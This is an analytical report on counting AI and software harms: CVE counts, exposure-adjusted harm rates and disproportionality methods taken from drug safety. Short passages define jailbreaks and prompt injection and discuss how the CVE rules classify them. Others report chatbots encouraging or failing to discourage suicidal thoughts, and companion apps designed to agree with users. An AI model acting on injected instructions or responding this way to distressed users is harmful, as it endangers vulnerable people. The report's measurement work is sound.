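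Meissner (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, quotes the computer scientist Peter Gutmann asking whether the policy was a form of "malicious compliance". Wheeler (2026), under the same title, defends the policy on the grounds that the kernel runs in everything from supercomputers to watches, so its developers often can't rule out that a bug is a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision should err on the side of assigning an identifier, which supports Wheeler's argument.

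That exchange followed a surge in Linux kernel CVEs in July 2026. Schaumann (2026), a system administrator, noted in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* that the team had published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours, after just over 40 in the rest of the month. To Schaumann, this showed that nobody could realistically prioritise kernel changes one at a time. Greg KH (2026) replied in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* that the entries had built up during six straight weeks of conferences and vacations, and that he had found time at a weekend to work through the queue.

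The kernel team normally assigns a CVE only after a fix is in a stable release, so people who had kept their systems up to date were already protected when the 432 entries appeared. The July spike in a monthly chart of CVEs would reflect one developer's schedule rather than a crisis.

Even a genuine kernel flaw affects only some users, because each system uses a small part of the code. Greg KH estimates that about 10% of kernel CVEs matter to a normal system. In one stable release described in the slides, 19 changes had CVEs, but only 4 of those changes affected Android's version of the kernel.

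### AI bug-finding in 2026

AI tools raised the number of known Linux kernel flaws in 2026. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* describes a chart by Kroah-Hartman of the flaws discovered per release. The number stayed near 500 for a long time, then reached about 1,200 with version 7.0 and was close to 2,000 by version 7.2. The magazine notes that the increase reflects more discovery rather than more flaws, since some may have been there for years.

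The tools also produced many duplicate reports. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). A report adds to the CVE count only if it concerns a new flaw, so the number of reports can grow much faster than the count.

Other companies saw similar jumps. *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days* (2026), an article by the IT services firm noze, says Microsoft fixed 570 vulnerabilities in its July update, almost three times the previous record, set in June. A Microsoft executive attributed the faster pace to AI that can find more issues across more code.

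The rate of CVEs for Google's Chrome browser rose even more, from about 6 a week in Kroah-Hartman's 2024 slides to about 61 a week in the first half of 2026, when gregkh (2026) counted 1,584. AI bug-finding is a likely cause, but a change in which flaws Google publishes could also account for part of the tenfold rise.

Whether kernel CVEs rose or fell in the first half of 2026 depends on the 2025 baseline. gregkh counted 2,309 in that half-year. noze describes a pace of roughly 50 a week in 2025, or 1,300 in half a year, which would mean a 78% rise. Mondoo counts 5,803 for all of 2025, or about 2,900 in half a year, which would mean a 20% fall. Entries for older bugs may explain much of the difference between the two baselines.

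Finding a flaw does not make the code less safe. Suppose a browser contains 400 flaws, and its developers normally find 20 of them in half a year. With a new AI tool, they find 250 and fix them all, but introduce 5 new ones. The half-yearly count rises from 20 to 250, so someone who judged the browser by its CVEs would think it had become more than twelve times worse, even though the number of flaws in it fell from 400 to 155.

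This holds for people who install the fixes. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, so people who delay their updates may be in more danger for a while. Greg KH expects it to take at least 18 months to work through the kernel problems that AI is uncovering, and warns that people must keep updating throughout.

Dating each flaw by when developers introduced it, instead of when someone found it, is a better way to judge the code. gregkh says that version 5.15 has the most flaws of any kernel release by this measure. It came out in 2021, so many of the CVEs published since then describe mistakes that were already several years old. This method favors recent releases, because researchers have had less time to find their flaws. Przymus and colleagues also caution that the introduction dates are approximate.

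### Open-source AI tools and hosted models

Open-source AI software includes vLLM, which runs language models on a user's own servers, and LangChain, which helps developers build applications around them. A flaw in such software is likely to get a CVE. Anyone can read the code and look for flaws, and the developers have to announce fixes because a fix protects users only once they install it.

A hosted model such as ChatGPT runs on the company's own servers. Outsiders can't read the code, and the company can fix a flaw without its customers doing anything. The CVE Program's rules cover hosted products. A CVE Numbering Authority must not refuse an identifier solely because a flaw involves AI or a cloud service, and entries for flaws that affect only hosted services carry a special tag. But the rules recommend disclosure when the flaw could cause significant harm or when other people need to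 act. If a company judges that neither is true, it can fix the flaw without disclosing it.

The same programming mistake may well produce a CVE in an open-source framework but none in a hosted chatbot. Models that a company uses only internally are even less visible, because the CVE rules discourage assigning identifiers to products that have never been publicly available.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, shows how hard it is to interpret a high count. Greg Kroah-Hartman counted 497 CVEs for it in the first half of 2026, fourth on his list of products and nearly twice Firefox's 255. One participant in the discussion called it "honestly scary" that such a new project had so many. Kroah-Hartman instead praised OpenClaw for documenting all of its issues properly.

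OpenClaw's number looks worse relative to the size of its code. Another participant estimated that OpenClaw had 382,000 lines, while Przymus and colleagues put the kernel at over 40 million.

| | OpenClaw | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| New CVEs, January–June 2026 | 497 | 2,309 |
| Lines of code | About 382,000 | Over 40 million |
| New CVEs per million lines | About 1,300 | Under 60 |

OpenClaw had more than 20 times as many new CVEs per line of code as the kernel. Its code could be worse, and an agent that reads untrusted messages and runs commands gives attackers many openings. The difference could also arise because OpenClaw is a young project being searched thoroughly for the first time, while people have been removing flaws from the kernel for decades. A rival agent with closed code and 10 CVEs might have more flaws than OpenClaw or fewer.

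Lines of code are an imperfect denominator for CVE counts. In a discussion with Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl and posts as bagder (2026), someone pointed out that the kernel has 200 times as much code as curl but not 200 times as many CVEs. Much of the kernel's code is drivers for particular hardware, which most systems never run.

Rewards for finding bugs also raise CVE counts. Participants in the OpenClaw discussion described leaderboards for people who find flaws in WordPress plugins, and said some contributors submit huge numbers every month.

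Kroah-Hartman argues that commercial vendors such as Apple and Microsoft publish only the flaws they rate "high", while open-source projects have to publish everything because they don't know how people use their code. This may be too sweeping, since noze reports that only around 60 of the 570 flaws Microsoft fixed in July were rated critical. Still, the rules allow companies to leave out flaws they consider minor, so his general point about comparing counts is sound.

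### Model behaviour and the CVE rules

CVE rules require a flaw to have some effect on security, so many failures of AI systems don't qualify. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, for example, may appear in an incident database but would not normally get a CVE. Black Kite, a company that rates cyber risk, counts over 2,100 AI-related CVEs in 2025, or about 4.4% of the total, but any such figure depends on what the analyst considers AI-related.

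Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety restrictions, mostly fall outside the scheme as well. Under the rules, getting around an inherently imperfect detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. Filters that try to block harmful requests seem to be inherently imperfect in this sense.

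Prompt injection is harder to classify. It occurs when a model treats text in a web page, email or file as an instruction from its user. Black Kite reports that the security community now recognises prompt injection as a class of vulnerability, often with scores above 9. Black Kite also says that the coding tools GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code received their first high-severity CVEs in 2025.

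The CVE scheme works best for a flaw that is present in one version and gone in the next. Suppose an injected instruction succeeds in 3% of attempts against one version of a model and 1% against the next. The developers have reduced the problem but not removed it, and they have no obvious point at which to call it fixed. Thousands of different prompts may also exploit the same weakness, and it is hard to tell which are independently fixable.

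Under the CVE rules on shared technology, when many products have a flaw because they all rely on another product's functionality, each vulnerable product gets its own CVE if there is a secure way to use that functionality. Otherwise, a single CVE covers them all. Security experts could reasonably disagree about whether anyone can safely let a language model read untrusted text and act on it. Depending on the answer, a hundred vulnerable AI assistants could produce a hundred CVEs or one.

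### Do the counts still carry information?

CVE counts do provide some information. Each valid entry shows that a flaw existed, and OpenClaw's 497 entries mean a lot of updates for anyone who runs it. If a product's publication policy and how hard people look for flaws in it stay roughly constant, a change in its count may well reflect a change in the code. A large count could also be a rough sign that the software is large and complex, which gives attackers more ways to attack it.

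What most people want to know is whether attackers will use the flaws. CISA's KEV catalogue offers a partial answer, because it lists only flaws that attackers have actually exploited. SOCRadar's September 2026 table compares vendors on both measures:

| Vendor | CVEs | In the KEV catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 258 | 0 |
| Cisco | 247 | 12 |
| GitLab | 214 | 0 |

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had slightly more CVEs than Cisco, which makes networking equipment. As far as CISA knew, attackers had exploited about 5% of Cisco's and none of Nvidia's. If each of Nvidia's flaws had been as likely to enter the catalogue as each of Cisco's, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 400,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Three vendors are too few to show how well CVE counts predict exploitation in general, but vendors with nearly equal counts can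 have very different records of exploitation.

The KEV catalogue removes one problem with CVE counts, since a vendor can't raise its total just by publishing more minor flaws. But it has its own detection bias, because someone has to notice an attack, work out which flaw the attacker used and share the evidence before the flaw is listed. Attacks on equipment that security teams watch closely are more likely to reach the catalogue than a quiet theft from a small company's AI server. Recent flaws have also had less time to attract attackers, so a vendor that published most of its CVEs last month will tend to look better than it should.

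The catalogue lists only flaws that have a CVE, so a flaw in a hosted AI model that the company fixes silently can't appear, even if attackers had been using it for months. Evidence of those attacks may exist only in the company's own logs.

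## Dividing by use: exposure and harm rates

To turn a count into a rate, we divide it by a measure of exposure. Doing this to the equation for expected records gives:

**records ÷ exposure = harm rate × recording probability**

Extra use alone no longer raises the figure, but a higher recording probability still does.

### Choosing a denominator

Analysts can measure exposure in users, conversations, tasks, installations or people affected, and the choice can change which of two systems has the higher harm rate. Suppose a database records every harm from two hypothetical products, a companion app and a general assistant. People open the companion app often for short chats, and the general assistant less often for long ones.

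| | Companion app | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 40 | 200 |
| Users | 1 million | 10 million |
| Conversations | 200 million | 500 million |
| Messages | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| Harms per million users | 40 | 20 |
| Harms per million conversations | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Harms per billion messages | 20 | 10 |

The companion app is twice as harmful as the assistant per user and per message, but half as harmful per conversation. All three rates are correct. A parent deciding whether a child should have an account needs the rate per user, because it covers everything a typical user does. The rate per conversation is more useful to someone deciding which product to ask a single question.

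Santoro describes the same difficulty in hospitals, where the denominator could be every output of an AI system, every clinical decision it informs or every patient encounter in which it is active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of which no clinician sees. Encounters are the easiest to count, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the diagnosis. Decisions seem the best of the three, and hospitals could count them if their record systems flagged AI advice, which most don't. Even then, hospitals would need to compare outcomes with those of care given without the AI to tell whether it caused the bad ones.

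Often nobody has the right denominator. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but no regulator counts the hiring decisions that AI influences. Self-driving cars are an exception, because regulators collect both crash reports and miles driven.

### Monitoring questions and trend classes

The 2026 framework by Mengesha and colleagues requires analysts to choose the denominator before they look at the data. They start with a monitoring question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event to count and T the timeframe. S and O together define exposure.

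The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods. The evidence for each estimate falls into one of four tiers:

1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes.
2. A combination of partial sources and proxies.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

Overall confidence equals confidence in the weaker estimate. Declining to give an estimate counts as a finding, which stops analysts from treating missing data as evidence that no harm occurred.

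The final step combines the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per unit of exposure.

| Class | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising |
| Receding | Falling | Falling |

A question is unclassifiable unless the evidence can establish both trends. In the statistical version of the method, a change of less than about 5% also counts as no trend. The classes describe only direction, so harm can be classed as "mitigating" while the total number of victims grows.

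### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example is about conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It compares 2024 with 2025 and counts the conversations in which a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

No source directly measures how many people in the US use chatbots each week, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from proxies. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, and took the roughly 18% who were in the US. They then scaled the result up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to include other companies' chatbots. That gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

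OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, so here too the choice of denominator matters. Applying the 0.15% rate to every week gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

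To estimate harmful responses, they multiplied the number of these conversations by the share of ChatGPT's responses that were undesirable. They put that share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, after OpenAI had changed its default model twice. The estimated totals were 2.4 million harmful responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

**(4 ÷ 2.4) ÷ (12 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.67 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.56**

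The share of relevant conversations that led to harm therefore fell from 60% to 33%, or to about 0.56 of its earlier level. Total harm grew by two thirds, but the case is classed as mitigating because exposure rose by more.

The paper acknowledges that comparing whole years hides changes within them. If the number of users grew linearly during 2025, the same inputs imply about 640,000 harmful responses in July and under 130,000 in December. The December total would be well below the 2024 monthly average.

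Mengesha and colleagues give the mitigating class a weight of 58.6%, unclassifiable 31.6% and escalating 9.8%. They judged that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two either way and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then simulated many possible values. By their formulas, harm per conversation falls in roughly 82% of simulations and rises in about 14%. They treat only the difference, about 68%, as classifiable, and divide it between mitigating and escalating in proportion to the original shares. The weights therefore depend on the analysts' rough judgement of the error in their estimates.

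### How much depends on OpenAI's figures

The harm estimate is the exposure estimate times the share of bad responses, so most of the exposure estimate cancels when we divide harm by exposure. User numbers affect only how much weight each month gets. If the true share of users in distress were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, harm and exposure would both double in both years, and the ratio would still be 0.56. The fall in harm per conversation comes almost entirely from the drop in the share of bad responses from 60% to 20% to 8%, and all three percentages derive from OpenAI's publications.

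OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 conversations that it chose because they were likely to go wrong. It scored the August version of GPT-5 at 77% compliant with its standards and the October version at 91%. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides a small independent check on the 60%. It examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o, the model that preceded GPT-5. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases and did neither in about 44%. The 44% is below 60% even among people who reported harm, but 69 messages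 from 19 people are too few to settle the matter.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. OpenAI estimates that its October update cut non-compliant responses by 65% in real traffic, which fits the drop from 20% to 8%. But when clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers, well short of the 87% cut that a drop from 60% to 8% represents. If we use the clinicians' figure from August 2025 onwards, harm per conversation falls to about 0.7 of its earlier level instead of 0.56.

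The boldest assumption is that one company's figures hold for all chatbots. As of May 2026, Google had not released comparable figures for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. If ChatGPT handled two thirds of the relevant conversations in 2025 and every other chatbot stayed at 60%, the ratio would again be about 0.7, or about 0.8 if we also use the clinicians' figure. There is still a fall after both changes, so the mitigating label looks reasonable. It could still be wrong for companion platforms such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users.

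Incident databases barely affect the result. The matching entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) imply at least 2 harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase comes from two entries that each cover many cases, one of which relies on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. The method uses such counts as a lower bound on harm. Even 110,025 is under 3% of the 4 million estimate, so deleting every entry would barely change the weights.

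OpenAI cautions that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers, and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. A change in definitions could therefore look like a change in safety, and outsiders would have no second source to check the figures against.

### Attacks without a denominator

The framework works poorly for deliberate harm because attackers don't report how often they try, and victims seldom report failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues used Verizon's breach reports to examine AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Of the recorded incidents at large firms, 87% were breaches in the first year and 96% in the second. These shares are probably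 high because firms deal with failed attacks internally, not because attackers almost always succeed. Mengesha and colleagues label the question unclassifiable.

For investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images, video or audio), the choice is again between a poor denominator and an unknown one. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The number of US adults who use the internet barely changed, so complaints per internet user, which describe a resident's risk of losing money, rose by about half. If scammers made three times as many attempts, though, complaints per attempt fell by about half. That rate would describe how well people resist each attempt, but nobody knows the number of attempts.

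### Heavy and light users

A rate per user or per conversation treats all users or all conversations as interchangeable. The 19 people whom Moore and colleagues studied exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots, an average of more than 20,000 each. A count of users would give each of them the same weight as someone who asked for one recipe. Their conversations also varied in ways that matter for risk. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Because these people took part after reporting harm, their logs can't be used to estimate how common such harm is.

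*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) compared heavy users with a control group and found that heavy users generally showed more signs of emotional engagement. Most interactions contained few such signs, but a few users showed them in a large fraction of their conversations.

If heavy users face more risk per conversation, an influx of light users can lower the overall rate without making anyone safer. Suppose heavy users have 10 million conversations a year, with 10 harms per million, and light users also have 10 million, with 1 harm per million. That is 110 harms in 20 million conversations, or 5.5 per million. If light users' conversations grow to 90 million and nothing else changes, there are 190 harms in 100 million conversations, or 1.9 per million. The overall rate has fallen by almost two thirds, though neither group's rate has changed. Analysts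 can avoid mistaking this for an improvement in safety by calculating a separate rate for each group, but companies rarely publish the figures needed.

### Proxies that measure something else

If nobody publishes usage figures, analysts may substitute something they can count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses GitHub stars as the denominator for 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID. Stars are bookmarks that people give to projects on the code-sharing site. The paper adds up the stars for eight deepfake tools and halves each star's weight every 24 months to allow for tools going out of date.

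Between February and September 2025, the AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the study, but after adjustment for stars and media attention, the risk was close to its historical average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether risk had really returned to normal or the denominator had grown faster than the numerator. They describe their results as reporting patterns relative to the availability of tools, not as risk adjusted for exposure.

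That caution seems right, because someone can star a project and never run it, or star it and make thousands of fake videos. Commercial deepfake apps may have no GitHub page. A rise in stars might cause harm by drawing attention to a tool, but it still wouldn't show how many deepfakes people made.

### The insurers' index

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose contributors include insurers and AI researchers, tries to estimate a trend for advanced AI as a whole. Its incident index averages four series: AIID incidents, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic (such as banned accounts). Its usage index combines ChatGPT and Gemini user numbers, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data models process, and business spending on AI models, which counts twice. Most of the series start at 1 in 2023, though several have no data for that year.

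By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents had grown by an average of roughly 100% a year and usage by an average of roughly 350%, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level.

The contributors recalculated the ratio without one or two of the series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception omitted both the AIID and the lawsuits, which left only company disclosures with very little data for 2023. With one series left out, the 2025 figure ranged from 11.2% to 30.9%.

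The size of the fall depends heavily on the denominator. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell only to 87.5% of their 2024 level by 2025, though that comparison covers only one year. Business spending is an odd measure of exposure to harms that mostly affect consumers. The volume of data processed is also an imperfect measure, because it rises when models do more hidden reasoning before answering, even if people ask no more questions.

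The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. Three annual figures are too few to establish a statistical trend. The incident index mixes harms that happened with misuse that companies stopped and claims that courts haven't decided. Counts of banned accounts and moderation actions also rise when a company invests in detection, so the true fall in harm would be steeper than the index shows.

Leaving out one or two series is a good test of whether the result depends on them, but it can't detect a bias that most of the series share, such as the shift in usage towards lighter or more routine tasks.

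Even with a perfect usage index, the ratio of recorded incidents to use would still depend on the probability that harm is recorded. A fall to 19.6% of its earlier value could mean that harm per use fell by about 80%, that harm per use stayed the same while the probability of recording it fell by about 80%, or some mixture of the two. If underreporting in the AIID is growing, as the contributors suspect, that would lower the ratio without any gain in safety.

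## Disproportionality analysis: comparing the mix of failures

For decades, drug regulators have received reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and drug companies without being told how many people took each drug and came to no harm. According to *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary drug, the painkiller paracetamol had 727 reports of adverse reactions in people in 2024 and meloxicam had 10. But people also take far more paracetamol.

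Disproportionality analysis compares what the reports are about instead of how many there are. If liver damage makes up 12% of the reports for one drug and 2% of the reports for all the others, a regulator has a reason to investigate whether that drug damages the liver. Regulators call this a signal, meaning a statistical hint that doesn't establish that the drug causes the harm.

### How regulators came to use it

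Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, trace the idea to the 1970s and its first use to 1992. A few organisations began screening their databases with it in the late 1990s because they had more reports than anyone could read. The FDA, the US drug regulator, receives about two million reports a year, according to its white paper *Data Mining at FDA*. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, held almost 40 million by the end of 2024, excluding suspected duplicates. Software finds the drugs and events that are reported together more often than expected, and experts read those reports first.

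Screening has found real problems. *Bayesian confidence propagation neural network* (2007) lists two found by routine screening at the World Health Organization: glaucoma in people taking the epilepsy drug topiramate, and withdrawal symptoms in newborns exposed to a common type of antidepressant. The FDA credits the method with revealing fever-related seizures in young children after the 2010–11 Fluzone flu vaccine.

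### Four measures from one table

Take an invented database of 1,000 AI incident records, of which 120 concern System A.

| | Privacy | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30 (a) | 90 (b) | 120 |
| All other systems | 80 (c) | 800 (d) | 880 |

The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed on British data. It divides privacy's share of A's records by its share of everyone else's:

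**PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 25% ÷ 9.1% = 2.75**

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) credits it to the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman and colleagues, who argued for it in 2004.

**ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (30 ÷ 90) ÷ (80 ÷ 800) = 3.33**

*Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) gives the usual formula for its 95% interval:

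**exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]**

For System A the interval runs from about 2.1 to 5.3. The smallest count, the 30 privacy records, has the most effect on the interval's width because it contributes more than half of the sum under the square root.

The information component (IC) compares a system's observed count of privacy failures with the count we would expect if privacy failures made up the same share of every system's records. *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* (Bate, Lindquist and Edwards, 1998) introduced it for the World Health Organization's database. System A has 12% of all records, so we would expect it to have 12% of the 110 privacy records, or 13.2.

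**IC = log₂(observed ÷ expected) = log₂(30 ÷ 13.2) = 1.18**

An IC of 0 means the observed count equals the expected count, and each additional point means the ratio of observed to expected doubles. Analysts now usually add half a record to both counts, which gives log₂(30.5 ÷ 13.7), or 1.15. The ratio of 30 to 13.2 is 2.27, which is lower than the PRR because the expected count includes A's own records, while the PRR compares A only with other systems.

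William DuMouchel proposed the approach behind the fourth measure, the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999). It deals with the extreme ratios that tiny counts produce. If we expect 0.01 reports of a pair and get one, the ratio is 100, but a single report is weak evidence.

To calculate an EBGM, the analyst first fits a distribution of true ratios to the whole table. This distribution combines one component for the many pairs with nothing unusual about them and another for the few with a real excess. The analyst then combines the distribution with each pair's own count, which pulls the ratio towards typical values. This pull, known as shrinkage, is stronger for smaller counts. In the FDA's data, a pair with one report and a raw ratio of 10,000 has an EBGM close to 1.

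Calculating an EBGM requires the full table of systems and harms, but Tan and colleagues show the effect with a simpler, fixed distribution that amounts to adding half a record to both the observed and expected counts. One report against 0.01 expected becomes 1.5 ÷ 0.51, so the ratio falls from 100 to 2.94. System A's ratio only falls from 2.27 to 2.23, because it is based on 30 records and an extra half makes little difference.

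The table below applies the usual thresholds. Those for the PRR come from Evans and colleagues, and the rest come from *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2023). Chi-squared measures how far a table departs from what chance would produce. The last row uses the simple distribution instead of a fitted one.

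| Measure | Usual threshold | System A and privacy | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-squared of at least 4 and at least 3 records | 2.75, with chi-squared about 26 | Yes |
| ROR | Lower end of 95% interval above 1, with at least 3 records | 2.1 | Yes |
| IC | Lower end of 95% interval above 0 | About 0.6 | Yes |
| EBGM | Lower end of 90% interval at least 2 | About 1.6 | No |

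The same 30 records pass three tests and fail the fourth, mainly because the fourth requires confidence that the ratio is at least 2, while the ROR and IC tests require only confidence that there is some excess. Tan and colleagues prefer the estimate and its interval to a pass-or-fail result. For example, two pairs can both have an estimated ratio of 1.5, but if one has an interval from 1.05 to 4.95 and the other from 1.45 to 1.65, only the second estimate is precise.

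### What cancels

We can write each of A's counts as a product of the three factors behind any expected count:

**a = A's exposure × A's rate of privacy harm × recording probability of A's privacy failures**

**b = A's exposure × A's rate of other harm × recording probability of A's other failures**

Dividing a by b cancels A's exposure. If the two recording probabilities are equal, they cancel too, leaving only the ratio of the two harm rates.

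Suppose a newspaper assigns a team to System A, and this doubles A's records of every kind, to 60 on privacy and 180 on other harms. Privacy still makes up 25% of A's records, so the PRR is still 2.75 and the ROR 3.33. The IC falls from 1.18 to 1.0 because A's extra records also raise the expected count. The drop hardly matters in a database with thousands of drugs, but it could matter in an AI database where one developer has a large share of the records.

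The ROR is also unaffected when reporters watch some harms more closely than others. Suppose the press starts reporting three times as many privacy failures for every system. A then has 90 privacy records and the others have 240. The ROR is (90 ÷ 90) ÷ (240 ÷ 800), which is again 3.33, while the PRR falls to 2.17. With AI incidents, reporters are likely to watch both some systems and some harms more closely than others, so the ROR is the best starting point of the four.

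Cancellation is less complete for the comparison group. It pools many systems, and those with the most records dominate its mix of failures.

### Notoriety bias

Neither the ROR nor any other measure calculated from the table can correct for extra scrutiny of one kind of failure in one system. Suppose System A has an ordinary mix of failures, with 10 privacy records among 100. Its PRR is 10% ÷ 9.1%, or 1.1. Then a scandal triples the chance that A's privacy failures, and only those, become records. A now has 30 privacy records among 120, as in the table above, and its PRR is 2.75, although the system hasn't changed. The table would look the same if A had leaked more data instead.

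Drug researchers call this notoriety bias. Up to 1998, VigiBase had one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. That year a medical journal published a fraudulent paper linking the two, and later retracted it. In 1999 there were 42 such reports, when 0.4 were expected. Fusaroli and colleagues add that reports of autism with other vaccines also became disproportionate, although none of those vaccines causes autism.

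The antipsychotic drug sertindole is a closer parallel to System A, because regulators acted on the signal. Doctors knew that sertindole could affect heart rhythm. In Britain, deaths suggesting a rhythm problem made up almost ten times as large a share of reports for sertindole as for similar drugs, and it was then suspended in November 1998. Moore, Hall and colleagues (2003), in *Biases affecting the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) in spontaneous reports pharmacovigilance databases*, compared these reports with studies that had followed patients directly. Death rates were essentially the same for sertindole and the other drugs, but cardiac deaths had been two to three times as likely as other deaths to be reported to the regulator. European regulators lifted the suspension in October 2001. That difference in reporting can't by itself turn a ratio of 1 into almost 10, and Moore and colleagues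 also point to effects of surveillance and market size.

Dates can help identify notoriety bias. If A's privacy records jump just after a famous leak and most of the added records describe older events, increased attention is the more likely explanation. If most describe new events, the jump is harder to interpret, because a new version of the model might have made privacy failures more common.

Another option is to ask how strong the reporting bias would have to be to explain the disproportion. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, prove a bound for a related problem, using reports of bad experiences with one system to test whether some group suffers more than others. If a group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of the users, and its number of reports per harm is at most b times the average, then its true risk is at least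 β ÷ b times the average. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

The same reasoning works for the ROR. The lower end of System A's interval is 2.1. If we are confident that extra attention to its privacy failures inflates the ROR by a factor of at most 1.5, the true ROR is at least 1.4. If the factor could be 3, as in the scandal above, attention could explain the whole excess. Nobody knows the factor exactly, but readers can judge whether a threefold bias is believable for the company in question.

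### Masking and clusters

A scandal about one system can also hide a problem in another. Suppose System B suffers a famous breach that adds 200 privacy records to the comparison group, bringing it to 280 privacy records among 1,080, or 26%. System A's share is still 25%, so its PRR falls from 2.75 to 0.96 and the signal disappears.

This is masking, and it can last for years. Statins, the cholesterol drugs, are well known to cause muscle breakdown and account for 43% of the reports of it in VigiBase. Those reports raised the expected count for every other drug. By 2003 the antidepressant venlafaxine had 15 reports of muscle breakdown against 23 expected, which looked reassuring. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the reports of muscle breakdown with statins, venlafaxine had 14 against 6 expected. The ordinary analysis showed no signal for venlafaxine until 2010.

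Repeated records of one event are a separate problem, because the formulas treat every record as independent evidence. If 20 of A's 30 privacy records describe the same leak, merging them into one leaves 11 privacy records out of 101 in total, and the PRR drops to 1.2.

Records can also depend on one another without being duplicates. VigiBase has 886 reports of lost capacity for pleasure among users of the chemotherapy drug docetaxel, against 101 expected. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% list the same seven complaints, a combination that appears only six other times in the database. Fusaroli and colleagues think the reports are highly likely to have come from a single court case. Excluding reports with that combination, there are 67 against 97 expected. The same problem is likely in AI databases when one law firm files many similar complaints about a chatbot.

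### Choosing the comparison group

Insulin can look as if it causes strokes because people take it for diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. VigiBase has 167 reports of insulin and stroke together, against 114 expected. Among reports that list diabetes as the reason for treatment, there are 81, against 166 expected, so the signal disappears when similar patients are compared.

AI analysts face a similar choice. Suppose System A is a chatbot, and 400 of the other 880 records concern self-driving cars and robots. Only 4 of those 400 are about privacy, since cars have few opportunities to disclose private information. Among the remaining 480 records, 76 are about privacy, or 16%. Using only these 480 for comparison lowers A's PRR from 2.75 to 1.6, because part of the apparent excess came from comparing a chatbot with cars and robots.

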